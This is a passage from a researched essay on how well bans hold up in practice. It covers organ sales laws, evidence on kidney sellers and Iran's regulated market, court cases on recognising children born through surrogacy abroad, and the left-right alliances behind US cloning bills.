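In 1983 H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence, proposed a company that would buy kidneys from healthy people, including poor people abroad, and supply them to American patients. No federal law prohibited this. Congress responded in October 1984 with the National Organ Transplant Act. Its ban, now in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), makes it a crime to acquire or transfer a human organ for transplantation in return for "valuable consideration", punishable by up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The Act lets hospitals and surgeons charge for their work and lets donors recover travel costs and lost wages, but donors may not profit.

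A US federal appeals court narrowed the Act slightly in 2011. The Act lists bone marrow as an organ, but the court allowed payment for blood-forming stem cells that clinics collect from a donor's bloodstream. The judges reasoned that these cells were by then part of the blood rather than the marrow.

The World Health Organization (WHO) first condemned the trade in human organs in 1987 and adopted guiding principles in 1991, which it revised in 2010. Principle 5, which the MOHAN Foundation's *International Practices of Organ Donation* reproduces, states that people should donate organs "without any monetary payment or other reward of monetary value". The principle allows donors to recover expenses and lost income. The principles do not bind governments, and each country decides how to carry them out.

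Doctors adopted their own code in 2008, when more than 150 people from 78 countries met in Istanbul. The Declaration of Istanbul condemns organ trafficking and transplant tourism as violations of equity, justice and respect for human dignity. It is not law either, but it gave transplant doctors a standard they could use to judge colleagues and pressure governments.

The Council of Europe's 2015 convention requires the states that join it to make it a crime to remove an organ from a living donor if anyone has offered the donor, or a third party, financial gain. Each state can decide whether to punish the sellers. The convention came into force in 2018, but fewer than half of the Council's members had ratified it by 2025. Most of the others have their own bans. The Council of Europe says in a guide that EU directives on blood, tissues and organs contain the same principle.

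### Merchandise and exploitation

The dignity argument is that a human body is not merchandise. Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and therefore no price. He considered the body part of the person, so in his view people may not sell pieces of themselves. By this reasoning, a sale is wrong even if the seller is rich, well informed and healthy afterwards. In its commentary on Principle 5, quoted in Human Trafficking Search's *Transplant Commercialism*, WHO objects that payment suggests "some persons lack dignity, that they are mere objects to be used by others".

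It is hard to explain why selling a kidney would violate human dignity when donating one does not. A man who gives his brother a kidney also lets surgeons use his body for someone else's benefit, and people admire him for it. Defenders of the ban can answer that the gift expresses his love for his brother, while a sale treats the kidney as interchangeable with cash. But the United States lets people sell blood plasma, and few people think that plasma sellers lose their dignity. A kidney, unlike plasma, does not grow back, but that is an objection about harm to the seller rather than dignity.

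According to the exploitation argument, if the sellers are mainly poor people in debt, their consent may be a sign that they had no acceptable choice. In 1998 the philosopher Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that a ban takes away what a poor person considers the best available option and puts nothing in its place. This objection is serious, but having the option can itself make poor people worse off. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found that moneylenders in southern India pressed debtors harder in districts where many people had sold a kidney. Once lenders know that a debtor can sell a kidney, they can treat it as a kind of collateral, even if the debtor never wanted to sell.

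The exploitation and dignity arguments support different laws. A government could reduce exploitation by paying donors itself, guaranteeing their medical care and turning away people in desperate need of money, but these measures would not answer the dignity argument. The World Health Assembly's *Human organ and tissue transplantation* (2010), the resolution that endorsed the revised principles, combines the two arguments by citing "human dignity and solidarity" as grounds for condemning both the purchase of body parts and the exploitation of the poor.

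### The shortage

In July 2026 more than 109,000 Americans were waiting for an organ, over 97,000 of them for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund (2026), a patients' charity. It says 11 people die each day waiting for a kidney, or about 4,000 a year. About 28,000 Americans received a kidney in 2025, and about one in four of those kidneys came from a living donor, the charity reported in May. Kidneys from living donors typically last longer than those from deceased donors.

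Surgeons worldwide transplanted about 172,000 organs in 2023, roughly 111,000 of them kidneys. WHO has long estimated that transplants meet no more than a tenth of the need. Paying people for organs could not close the whole gap, because many countries have too few surgeons and hospitals to transplant more kidneys.

### What is known about the black market

Writers on the organ trade often say that 5 to 10 per cent of transplants are illicit. The lower figure comes from a 2007 article by Yosuke Shimazono in WHO's *Bulletin*. He used press reports, medical papers and the few national figures on patients who had gone abroad to estimate that people who bought organs overseas made up about 5 per cent of all recipients in 2005. He called the result "a provisional picture". The higher figure seems to have come from WHO officials at about the same time and referred only to kidneys. Later writers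 combined the two figures and applied them to all organs.

The estimate is too weak to support claims about the trade today. Shimazono left out people who bought an organ in their own country, so his estimate may be too low. But he was describing a time when China, Pakistan and the Philippines openly served foreign patients, and all three have since restricted this. If the old percentages still applied, there would be between 8,600 and 17,000 illicit transplants a year. Nobody has documented anything close to that many or shown that the figure is wrong.

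The evidence about what happens to sellers is better. In 2001 Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people who had sold a kidney in Chennai, India, most of them after a 1994 law had banned the trade. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts. Brokers and clinics had promised them about $1,400 on average and paid about $1,070. Average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, three-quarters were still in debt, and 86 per cent said their health had got worse. 79 per cent said they would advise others against selling a kidney.

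A survey of 239 sellers in Pakistan, published in 2007, found much the same. They received about $1,380 on average, less than the agreed price, and 88 per cent said they were no better off. Many were bonded labourers who had sold a kidney to buy their freedom from an employer, and about a third would still encourage others to sell for such reasons. In Egypt, sellers typically received a few thousand dollars. Of the 50 whom researchers interviewed, four-fifths had spent the money within five months, and 94 per cent regretted the sale.

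These surveys are poor evidence about what a legal market would do. The researchers interviewed the sellers they could find, relied on those sellers' memories and did not compare them with similar people who had not sold an organ. Brokers also cheated many of the sellers, who could hardly complain to the police about an illegal deal. Advocates of payment reasonably blame some of the harm on the ban. But a court cannot easily restore someone's health, and most sellers were soon in debt again even when the broker had paid them.

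The first conviction under the American Act came 27 years after Congress passed it. In 2011 Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, a Brooklyn man, admitted arranging kidney transplants for three patients who had each paid him at least $120,000. The operations took place in American hospitals, whose staff had interviewed the donors, but Rosenbaum had coached donors and patients to pretend to be friends or relatives. The FBI caught him only because an informant in a corruption case led agents to him. A judge sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, and prosecutors did not charge the patients or the hospitals.

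British doctors did better in a later case. In 2022 a Nigerian senator, Ike Ekweremadu, brought a young street trader from Lagos to London to give a kidney to the senator's daughter. A hospital consultant doubted that the young man understood what he was agreeing to and refused to operate. The young man fled and went to the police, and in 2023 a court sentenced Ekweremadu to more than nine years in prison. Hospitals can thus stop a sale before it takes place, but only if staff realize the donor and patient's story is false.

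### Iran's regulated payments

Iran has let people sell kidneys within a state-regulated system since 1988. A patients' association matches donors with recipients, which is meant to keep brokers out. The government gives the donor a fixed sum and temporary health insurance. The recipient, or a charity if the recipient is poor, pays a further amount that the two sides negotiate. Foreigners may not buy kidneys from Iranians, so the system does not attract transplant tourists.

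Ahad Ghods, an Iranian kidney specialist who defends the system, and Shekoufeh Savaj reported in 2006 that it had eliminated the kidney waiting list by 1999. By the end of 2005, more than 15,000 of Iran's roughly 19,600 kidney transplants had come from living donors unrelated to the patient. Half of the recipients in a study they cited were poor, which counts against the fear that only the rich would benefit. Critics doubt the claim about the waiting list because many patients in small towns never reached a specialist who could have put them on it. Even so, few other countries with similar incomes performed as many transplants per person.

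The sellers fared less well. In the study that Ghods and Savaj cited, 84 per cent of them were poor. The surgeon Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 sellers in Kermanshah, in western Iran, and reported in 2001 that 85 per cent would definitely not sell again if they had another chance. Most said that selling had harmed their work, finances and health. Regulation therefore got more patients a kidney, but the system still relied on poor sellers who often regretted their decision. Zargooshi's study covered one fairly poor province, and a richer state could pay more and provide lifelong care, so Iran's experience is stronger evidence against a cheap regulated market than against organ markets in general.

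### Repugnance as a constraint

The American economist Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on market design, thinks economists should treat distaste for organ sales as a fact to work around. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he called a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them, whether or not the objectors are right. His examples include eating horse meat, which California bans, and dwarf-tossing. Such objections can fade over time, as they largely have for lending at interest, or grow, as they have for slavery.

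Roth noticed that people often find an otherwise admired act repugnant when money is involved, and he identified three worries behind this. Payment may turn a person into an object, it may coerce the poor, and it may lead to worse practices later. The first worry is the dignity argument. Roth did not try to settle whether it is sound, but he argued that a market designer who ignores such objections will fail.

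The economists Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested how firm the objections are. In a study published in 2015, they asked about 3,400 Americans whether they would support paying organ donors. About half did. Support was about 20 percentage points higher among those who had first read about the shortage and how payment might reduce it. In 2019 they published an experiment in which 2,666 Americans judged several payment systems while the researchers varied how many extra transplants each would produce. Most people gave the same answer whatever the number, but about 18 per cent opposed payment at first and accepted it if the gain was large enough.

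Those 18 per cent thought benefits could outweigh their objection, so they did not hold a dignity-based view in the strict sense, though the people who opposed payment whatever the gain may have. Participants especially disliked having patients pay donors directly, which they thought unfair. Many people who say they oppose organ sales may therefore be objecting to a system in which getting a kidney depends on wealth, and might accept one in which the state pays and doctors allocate kidneys by need.

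### Exchanging kidneys

Roth's answer to repugnance was to increase transplants without paying anyone. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and another couple has the opposite problem. Each woman can give a kidney to the other's husband. Surgeons usually operate on all four people at about the same time, because otherwise a woman whose husband had already received a kidney could back out, and no court would force her to donate. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, in which each patient's relative gives to the next patient.

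South Korean doctors carried out the first exchange in 1991. In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding the best set of swaps in a large pool of pairs, and then helped hospitals in New England set up an exchange. American surgeons now perform more than a thousand such transplants a year.

Paired kidney donation looks a little like a sale, since each couple gives a kidney in order to get one. Some hospitals feared that the kidney might count as "valuable consideration". In 2007 Congress exempted paired donation from the ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* describes. The pairs must sign a single agreement, and no money may change hands for the organs. Hardly anyone objected that the law violated dignity, although it permits a form of barter in body parts. This suggests that most supporters of the ban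 object to payment in money, or to the inequality it brings, rather than to a donor getting something valuable in return.

### Covering costs or rewarding donors

In 2026 American lawmakers made more progress on reimbursing donors than on rewarding them. The Honor Our Living Donors Act became law on 3 February. Before then, a donor's eligibility for federal help depended on the recipient's income, according to *Advocacy in Action* from ANNA, the kidney nurses' association. The federal programme covers travel, lodging, lost wages and care for children or elderly relatives. The American Kidney Fund expected it to have $7.5 million for the year, or only about $1,000 per living kidney donor. A March bill would cap payments at $10,000 per donor and open the programme to households with much higher incomes, according to Congress.wiki's *Expanding Support for Living Donors Act of 2026* (2026).

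The Living Donor Protection Act would give donors job-protected leave and stop insurers from charging them more merely because they had donated. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons announced on 2 December that the Senate had passed the bill, and the American Liver Foundation (2026) announced the same a day later. But EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026) found no such vote in the official record it checked. The House would still have to pass the bill.

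These measures are compatible with the ban because they aim only to make donation "cost-neutral", in the words of the American Society of Nephrology's *HRSA HOLD Implementation*, a letter from kidney specialists to the agency that runs the programme. Michigan's new tax credit of up to $10,000 also covers only expenses, for which donors have to show receipts. Reimbursement is fair to donors, but there is little sign yet that it leads many more people to donate. A health department plan published in October 2026 acknowledged that American living-donor rates had been flat since 2000, according to Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026).

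The U.S. Congress' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would go further by giving anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, paid even to people who owe no tax. The credit would cover kidneys removed between 2027 and 2036. Only 447 Americans gave a kidney to a stranger in 2023, so even a modest response would noticeably increase such donations. Supporters argue that the credit would pay for itself, because the government spends heavily on dialysis. The copy in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) as of July 2026 showed the bill still in committee, with 48 sponsors from both parties.

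The bill addresses exploitation fairly well. The government would pay, patients would get kidneys according to medical rules regardless of wealth, and a donor with an urgent debt would have to wait years for most of the money. But a poor person would still find $50,000 harder to refuse than a rich person would. The bill does nothing to answer the dignity argument, because the credit is a reward with monetary value.

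Its sponsors address the 1984 Act by declaring that the credit "shall not be treated as valuable consideration". The wording of the ban would stay the same, but the government would pay donors. British ministers used a similar device when they denied that mitochondrial donation was genetic modification. If Congress passes the bill, it will be the clearest case of erosion of the organ ban so far. Canadian legislators chose a non-monetary reward in 2026, when both houses approved a medal for living donors who had received no payment. The Canadian bill's author, Ziad Aboultaif, himself a donor, called such a donation a "priceless gift", according to the Western Standard's *Senate unanimously passes bill to award national medals to living organ donors*.

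### How far the ban has held

The ban has held up well as a legal norm. Iran is the only country with an established legal system of paid kidney donation, and Pakistan, the Philippines and Egypt all tightened their laws between 2007 and 2010, when demand was already high. The United States has so far made only narrow exceptions. In rich countries the ban also reduces actual sales. Rosenbaum's customers each paid more than $100,000 for a kidney, while sellers in Chennai had received about $1,000, so kidneys would be sold far more often if the law allowed it.

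Evasion persists because patients can travel and sellers are poor enough to take the risk, but it can be reduced. In 2008 Israel barred insurers from paying for transplants abroad that involved illegal organ trading, and the number of Israelis who went abroad for a kidney fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. The Philippines restricted transplants for foreigners in the same year, and the number of foreign recipients fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011. Some buyers probably went to other countries instead, but that would not easily explain Israel's drop, because the Israeli figures include patients who went to any country.

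A bought kidney is also easier to detect than an edited child. The recipient needs drugs for as long as the kidney lasts and usually gets them from a doctor at home, who can tell that the patient has had a transplant. Doctors have mostly kept quiet to protect their patients. Britain has since made it a crime for its residents to buy an organ abroad and has required doctors to report transplants their patients received overseas. Israel combined its restrictions with measures to help patients get lawful transplants. It compensated living donors for lost earnings and gave registered donors priority if they needed an organ themselves. Donations in Israel rose as travel for transplants fell, so patients had less reason to break the law.

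## Surrogacy and egg donation bans and travel abroad

In surrogacy, a woman carries and gives birth to a child for other people, known as the intended parents. The embryo usually comes from the intended father's sperm and an egg from the intended mother or a donor, so the surrogate has no genetic tie to the child. Surrogacy bans are unusually hard to enforce when couples hire a surrogate abroad because the child they bring home, unlike a kidney bought abroad, has rights.

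### What European countries forbid

Most European countries prohibit surrogacy. The European Court of Human Rights' *Advisory opinion concerning the recognition in domestic law* (2019) surveys 43 states other than France. Twenty-four prohibited surrogacy explicitly or by implication, nine permitted it and ten seemed to tolerate it.

France has prohibited surrogacy since a law of July 1994 on respect for the human body. Its Civil Code makes any agreement to bear a child for someone else void, as quoted in Service Public's official guide *GPA* (2026). Italy has punished surrogacy with prison since 2004, and its Constitutional Court wrote in 2017 that the practice intolerably offends women's dignity. Spain treats surrogacy contracts as void. Germany punishes the doctor but not the surrogate or the intended parents. Switzerland and Slovakia have put their bans in their constitutions.

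Supporters of these bans argue that surrogacy uses a woman's body as a means and treats a child as something to order. Defenders of unpaid surrogacy answer that payment causes the problem. Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister, reportedly favours legalising surrogacy if the surrogate is unpaid. Aurore Bergé, the minister for gender equality, considers women's dignity "completely incompatible with surrogacy", according to Geo News' *Top court rules France must recognise children born from surrogacy abroad* (2026).

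Bans on egg donation are rarer than bans on surrogacy and have been disappearing. Austria lifted its ban in 2015, and Norway voted to do so in 2020. Germany and Switzerland still have them. In 1990, German lawmakers feared that "split motherhood", in which one woman provides the egg and another gives birth, would harm the child's sense of identity. Studies of families can test this prediction.

Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the country's ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014. One reason was that the ban treated infertile couples unequally, because those with more money could get treatment abroad. The European Court of Human Rights had counted travel in favour of a similar Austrian ban when it upheld that ban in 2011. It noted that Austrians were free to go abroad for treatment and that Austrian law would then recognise them as parents.

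### How many people travel

Nobody keeps a European register of people who go abroad for fertility treatment. The usual estimate comes from a 2010 study by Françoise Shenfield and colleagues. They asked 46 clinics in six countries, including Spain, Belgium and the Czech Republic, to each give foreign patients a questionnaire for one month. They estimated from the 1,230 replies that at least 11,000 to 14,000 patients a year crossed a European border for treatment. Nearly a third of those who replied were Italian. About 70 per cent of the Italians and 80 per cent of the Germans gave the law at home as a reason for travelling.

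This is good evidence that bans make people travel, but not a reliable measure of how many travel today. The clinics chose to take part, the researchers had to guess how many patients the other clinics treated, and several countries have since changed their laws. The total also includes treatments other than egg donation.

French journalists often report that 200 to 500 French couples a year go abroad for surrogacy. Imaz Press' *la Cour de cassation se prononce sur la reconnaissance de la filiation* attributes the figure to a parliamentary report. The wide range suggests an informed guess, but American records make it plausible. Researchers at Emory University found that clinics in the United States transferred about 40,000 embryos to surrogates between 2014 and 2020, roughly a third of them for clients from abroad. China accounted for about 42 per cent of these foreign transfers, France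 for 9 per cent and Spain for a little less. All three countries prohibit surrogacy. The French share is about 170 transfers a year. The number of French couples using American clinics is lower, because some need more than one transfer, but other couples go to Canada, Ukraine or Greece.

No comparable records exist for most other destinations. Before the Russian invasion of 2022, press reports usually put surrogate births in Ukraine at 2,000 to 2,500 a year, most of them for foreigners, but these numbers came largely from people in the surrogacy industry.

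### From a foreign birth to recognition at home

Egg donation abroad raises hardly any legal difficulties afterwards. If a German woman becomes pregnant in Spain with a donated egg, German law regards her as the mother because she gives birth to the child, so no official needs to know where the egg came from.

In surrogacy, unlike egg donation, the woman who gives birth does not take the child home. The intended parents go to a country where surrogacy is legal, and a court or registrar there names them as the parents. When they return with the child, their own country must decide whether to accept the foreign papers. If it refuses, the child may have no legal parents in the country where it lives, because the surrogate has given up her rights and lives elsewhere.

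The European Court of Human Rights' *Mennesson v. France* (2014) is the leading case on what happens after a couple goes abroad for surrogacy. Sylvie Mennesson was infertile, so she and her husband Dominique went to California, where a surrogate carried a pregnancy conceived with his sperm and a donor's egg. The couple said that the surrogate received only her expenses, and that she and her husband earned much more than the Mennessons did. Before the twin girls were born in October 2000, a Californian court ruled that the Mennessons would be their legal parents.

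The French consulate in Los Angeles suspected surrogacy and refused to register the births, but the twins had American passports, so the family flew home anyway. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. In 2004 a judge ended it because the couple had acted in the United States, where surrogacy was not an offence. Since France could not punish the parents, its only remaining deterrent was to refuse to recognize them as the twins' parents. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld that refusal in 2011.

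The Mennessons complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court accepted that France could try to deter people from going abroad for surrogacy. It also found that France had not interfered too much with the couple's right to family life, since the family lived together in France much as other families did. But it ruled unanimously that France had violated the twins' right to private life, which includes being able to establish who one's parents are. The girls faced uncertainty about their nationality and would inherit on worse terms than other children. The effects of the French policy were "not limited to the parents alone", and the Court thought it especially hard to justify denying the girls a legal tie to their biological father.

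This reasoning is hard to reject, since the twins had broken no law. But it leaves a government with few effective penalties. The parents want most of all to be the child's legal parents, so refusing to recognize them is the penalty most likely to deter them, but it also harms the child.

The Italian law professor Emanuele Bilotti has proposed giving the child full financial claims, such as inheritance, against an intended parent with no biological tie, but recognising that adult as a parent only after a judge has assessed whether he or she is suitable, according to Avvenire's *Maternità surrogata, «sempre un disvalore»* (2026). This would protect the child financially without automatically giving the adults what they paid for. But until the judge decided, it would be unclear who could make decisions for the child, which is part of what the European Court objected to.

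### When deterrence prevailed

In *Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy* (2017), the one major case in which a state took the child away, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Italy. Donatina Paradiso and Giovanni Campanelli had permission to adopt a foreign child but waited years without finding one. They then paid a Moscow company to arrange a surrogate birth, using a donor's egg and, they believed, Campanelli's sperm. A boy was born in February 2011, and Russia registered the couple as his parents. Two days after he reached Italy, the Italian consulate in Moscow reported that his papers contained false information.

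A DNA test showed that Campanelli was not the father. The clinic later said it must have made a mistake and could not find out who was responsible. Social workers reported the couple were caring for the boy very well, but in October 2011 a court for minors ordered his removal to a children's home. The judges wrote that leaving him with the couple "would be equivalent to ratifying unlawful conduct".

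A first panel of the European Court of Human Rights found by five votes to two that Italy had violated the couple's rights. The court's larger Grand Chamber reversed this by eleven votes to six. It held that the couple had not formed a family with the boy in the legal sense, because they had no biological tie to him and had spent only a few months with him. It accepted that removing him interfered with their private life, but held that Italy was entitled to enforce its rules on adoption and surrogacy. It did not rule on the boy's own rights, because the couple had no standing to complain on his behalf. When the Grand Chamber ruled, he was nearly six and living with another family.

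The judgment is therefore less useful to governments than it seems. In most cases at least one intended parent is genetically related to the child, and parents who know about the case can order a DNA test before flying home. Even where there is no genetic tie, the state has to act within months and take a healthy baby from people who are looking after him well, which few governments would want to do often.

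### The opinion of 2019 and the French ruling of 2026

*Mennesson* had mainly settled the legal position of a biological father. In 2018 the French Court of Cassation asked the European Court about an intended mother with no genetic tie to the child. The European Court answered in an opinion of April 2019 that domestic law must offer some way to recognise her, because a "general and absolute impossibility" of doing so is incompatible with the child's interests. A state need not copy the foreign birth certificate into its register and may instead require her to adopt the child, as long as the procedure is quick and effective.

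This left states some control, since an adoption judge can examine each case, but it was unlikely to deter anyone from going abroad for surrogacy. The French government told the European Court of Human Rights that judges had granted nearly all such adoptions between July 2017 and May 2018. Seven of the surveyed states that prohibited surrogacy already let an intended mother with no genetic tie become the legal mother. In October 2019 the Court of Cassation recognised Sylvie Mennesson as the mother of the twins, who were about to turn nineteen.

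In 2021 the French parliament restricted the registration of foreign birth certificates, so parents began asking French courts to enforce the foreign judgments on which the certificates were based, a procedure called *exequatur*. Laurent Papaix and David Toto, two French men living in Canada, used it for their three children. Rémy Heitz, the chief prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, opposed them. Boursorama's *la Cour de cassation doit trancher sur la reconnaissance de la filiation* reports his warning that the remaining obstacles to surrogacy would be "purely economic". The couple's lawyer, Alice Meier-Bourdeau, answered that parentage is a child's right, not a reward for the parents.

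On 3 July 2026 the court's plenary assembly, its most senior bench, ruled that France must recognise both men as fathers. *French Supreme Court Confirms Surrogacy Foreign Judgments Are Not Per Se Contrary* (Codazzi-Nodet, 2026) explains the reasoning. The judges said that the ban on surrogacy derives from the constitutional principle of human dignity and is part of French public policy. The rights of the child are also part of public policy, so the court had to balance the two. It found no other procedure that was fast and certain enough, because the biological father could not adopt his own children and his husband could not adopt them until France had recognised the father.

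French courts will still check that the surrogate consented and that nobody trafficked the child. Parliament could create a quicker procedure, which might allow judges to refuse *exequatur* again. For now, the ban applies in full to clinics and agencies in France and has little effect on parents who return with a foreign judgment.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in December 2014, when it recognised a Californian judgment that named two men as a child's parents. The decision is consistent with the German rule that nobody may balance human dignity against other interests, because recognising a child's parents after the birth is a different act from arranging the birth. The same argument would probably protect a child cloned or genetically edited abroad.

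### Countries that closed

While European courts dealt with the children born through surrogacy abroad, the countries where surrogates lived were changing their laws. India was the main low-cost destination in the 2000s. In 2012 it began refusing surrogacy visas to single people and same-sex couples, and many of them went to Thailand instead. In 2014 an Australian couple was accused of leaving a baby with Down's syndrome with his Thai surrogate and taking home his twin sister. An Australian judge later found that they had not abandoned him, but by then Thailand had barred foreign couples from surrogacy.

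Some agencies had moved to Nepal, where Indian women travelled to serve as surrogates for foreigners. Nepal stopped the practice in autumn 2015, and India barred all foreign clients a few weeks later. Clinics then opened in Cambodia, which banned surrogacy in late 2016. Cambodian police later arrested dozens of pregnant surrogates, the women the ban was supposed to protect, and the authorities released many of them only after they promised to raise the children themselves.

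Much of the demand from married heterosexual couples went to Ukraine and Georgia, whose laws accept such couples. War disrupted surrogacy in Ukraine in 2022, and Russia barred foreigners from surrogacy in December of that year. Georgia's government announced in 2023 that it would do the same from 2024, but parliament did not pass the law in time. Other clients went to Greece, Mexico, Colombia or Northern Cyprus.

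Surrogacy is legal in Greece, but legality does not guarantee good treatment. *Inizia in Grecia il maxiprocesso all'utero in affitto* (Grotti, 2026) reports that managers of the country's best-known surrogacy clinic went on trial in October, accused of trafficking people "on an industrial scale". The court has not yet reached a verdict.

Closing a country to foreigners seeking surrogacy worked locally, as the Philippines' restrictions on kidney transplants for foreigners did. Openly advertised surrogacy for foreigners largely ended in India and Thailand. But countries closed at different times, so agencies could always move to another country, where they needed only a clinic and women willing to carry a pregnancy. Italian and Polish lawyers opposed to surrogacy, whose meeting Avvenire covered in April 2026, also concluded that national bans need joint action between states to be effective.

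### Italy punishes its citizens

Italy tried to close the gap that had ended the criminal case against the Mennessons. In October 2024 the Senate voted 84 to 58 to extend the 2004 ban to Italian citizens who use surrogacy abroad, even where it is legal. The law took effect that December. Offenders face three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The new rule applies only to Italians, although supporters called surrogacy a "universal crime".

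The law addresses the weakest point of the earlier bans by threatening the parents directly instead of denying the child a legal status. Prosecutors will have difficulty proving cases, because most of the evidence is in foreign clinics and a country that permits surrogacy has little reason to hand it over. Two men who return with a baby will attract attention, while a man and a woman may not. The child's rights could also become an issue again, because a child suffers when the parents are in prison or owe €600,000.

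As of late 2026, no conviction under the 2024 law appears to be public. The closest reported cases involve parents whom officials suspected of surrogacy. HotNews.ro's *Cazul copilului care are trei părinți recunoscuți legal* describes a four-year-old boy in Germany who lives with his biological father and the father's Italian-German husband. An Italian official refused to register the husband's adoption because he suspected surrogacy. The appeal court in Bari overruled him, and Italy now recognises both men and the boy's biological mother, a friend of theirs, as his parents. NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre sospettata* reports another case, in which judges held that suspicion about a foreign birth certificate was not enough to deny a mother a postponement of her sentence.

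Italy has since added surrogacy to its law against slavery. According to NT+ Diritto's *Le modifiche al codice penale*, a decree in force since July 2026 to implement an EU trafficking directive lists surrogacy among the forms of exploitation that can count as holding someone in subjection. Prosecutors will probably find this offence easier to defend in court, because it has a victim who can testify. It also covers much less, because it doesn't apply when the surrogate was free to refuse.

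### What travel says about a ban

Travel abroad shows that demand survived the ban and that some people can get around it, but the ban can still deter others. Surrogacy in the United States often costs well over $100,000, and even the cheaper destinations cost more than many couples can save. Others will not risk years of uncertainty over a child's papers. People who give up are harder to notice than those who travel because they do not appear in any record.

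A rough comparison with Britain suggests that the French ban may not reduce the total number of surrogacies by much. Britain has about as many people as France and allows surrogacy if the surrogate receives only reasonable expenses. In 2020 its courts transferred parentage to intended parents in just over 400 cases, including births abroad, a number within the range of the French estimate. But British law also limits supply, because it bans for-profit agencies and makes surrogacy agreements unenforceable. With a freer market, France might have many more cases than either figure.

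Even a large fall in the number of surrogacies would only partly satisfy someone who opposes the practice on grounds of dignity. A surrogate in Kyiv has the same dignity as one in Lyon, so moving the practice abroad does not make it less wrong. Opponents can still argue that France should not license or enforce what it considers a wrong, and that the ban protects French women from pressure to become surrogates. Both claims are reasonable, but a ban that sends clients to poorer countries may expose women there to more pressure.

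Better data could settle how much these bans reduce total use. Every country could publish how many parents ask it to recognise a surrogate birth each year, and where the births took place. Clinics in destination countries could report where their patients live, as American clinics already do. For egg donation, researchers could count treatments for Norwegian patients at home and abroad before and after legalisation. The ban had reduced use if the total then rose sharply, but not if treatment at home only replaced treatment abroad.

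Italy is the best test of whether the threat of prison deters people from going abroad for surrogacy. If the number of Italian clients at foreign clinics fell after December 2024 while the number of French and Spanish clients did not, the threat probably deterred people. Researchers would need to get these figures from the clinics, because Italian parents now have a strong reason not to tell anyone in Italy how their child was born.

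## Alliances between left and right behind the bans

Italy's law against surrogacy abroad came from a right-wing government, but some Italian feminists on the left also wanted surrogacy banned. A similar alliance formed in the United States in 2001, when opponents of abortion lobbied against cloning alongside women's health activists who had spent decades defending abortion. The two American groups wanted much the same law but had different ideas of whom it would protect.

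### Cloning in Congress

In February 1998 the sponsors of a Senate bill against all human cloning needed 60 votes to end debate and got 42, all from Republicans who opposed abortion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* notes that only anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives had lobbied visibly for that bill. By July 2001 activists from both sides of the abortion dispute were supporting a similar House bill, under which anyone who cloned a human embryo could face ten years in prison, according to *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001).

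The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 162. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters of the bill who had voted for abortion rights at least three-quarters of the time. If all 21 had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 244 to 183. Its sponsors therefore needed votes from the left only in the Senate, where opponents could again demand 60 votes.

In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, published a statement in which left-wing writers and activists supported a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. The signatories included Naomi Klein, Norman Mailer and Howard Zinn. According to the text in FET's *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021), a page from Rifkin's foundation, they feared that companies would pay women to risk their health by providing eggs, and that cloning would lead to a commercial form of eugenics. They were also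 dismayed that someone had patented cloned human embryos.

The statement objects to turning human life into "manufactured products, commodities and utilities", which is close to Kant's objection to putting a price on people, though it does not use the word "dignity". Religious conservatives made a similar complaint. In First Things' *The Time Has Come to Outlaw Human Cloning*, Wesley J. Smith quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's warning that research cloning reduces an embryo to "mere thingness". Both groups thought that cloning treated human life as a thing, but conservatives were concerned above all with the embryo, and the left with the women who would supply the eggs and the children whom parents might order to specification. Smith shared both concerns. He had signed Rifkin's statement, and he wanted a ban partly to protect women from a "human egg rush".

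The anti-abortion groups saw that their new allies could reach senators who would not listen to them. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) reports that the National Right to Life Committee and similar groups publicly played down their part so that environmentalists and feminists could approach liberal Democrats. The left-wing groups were also wary of the association. The Center for Genetics and Society, which supports abortion rights, complained that newspapers treated the alliance as a curiosity and did not explain how much its concerns differed from those of conservatives. The sociologist Nancy Whittier has described a similar relationship between feminists and conservatives who opposed pornography in the 1980s. They remained opponents on most issues, and each risked its reputation among its usual allies by appearing to cooperate with the other.

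### The split over research

The allies agreed on banning the cloning of children but disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, had testified for the House bill and signed Rifkin's statement. But in *Statement of Judy Norsigian* (Norsigian, 2002), she told a Senate committee that she wanted a moratorium on research cloning while Congress wrote rules for it. She supported taking stem cells from embryos left over after IVF, which religious conservatives considered killing. Her main worry was the demand for eggs. One researcher had predicted 1.7 million stem cell treatments a year, and Norsigian calculated that these would require at least five million eggs.

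That same month, a hundred biologists, ethicists and activists wrote to Senate leaders asking for a ban on cloning children and an indefinite moratorium on research cloning. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* objected that the letter did not say when or why the moratorium should end, which made the moratorium hard to tell from a ban. The criticism was fair, but the two groups differed over whether regulation could ever be enough. Strict rules on egg collection could have satisfied Norsigian, but not someone who thought the research killed a human being.

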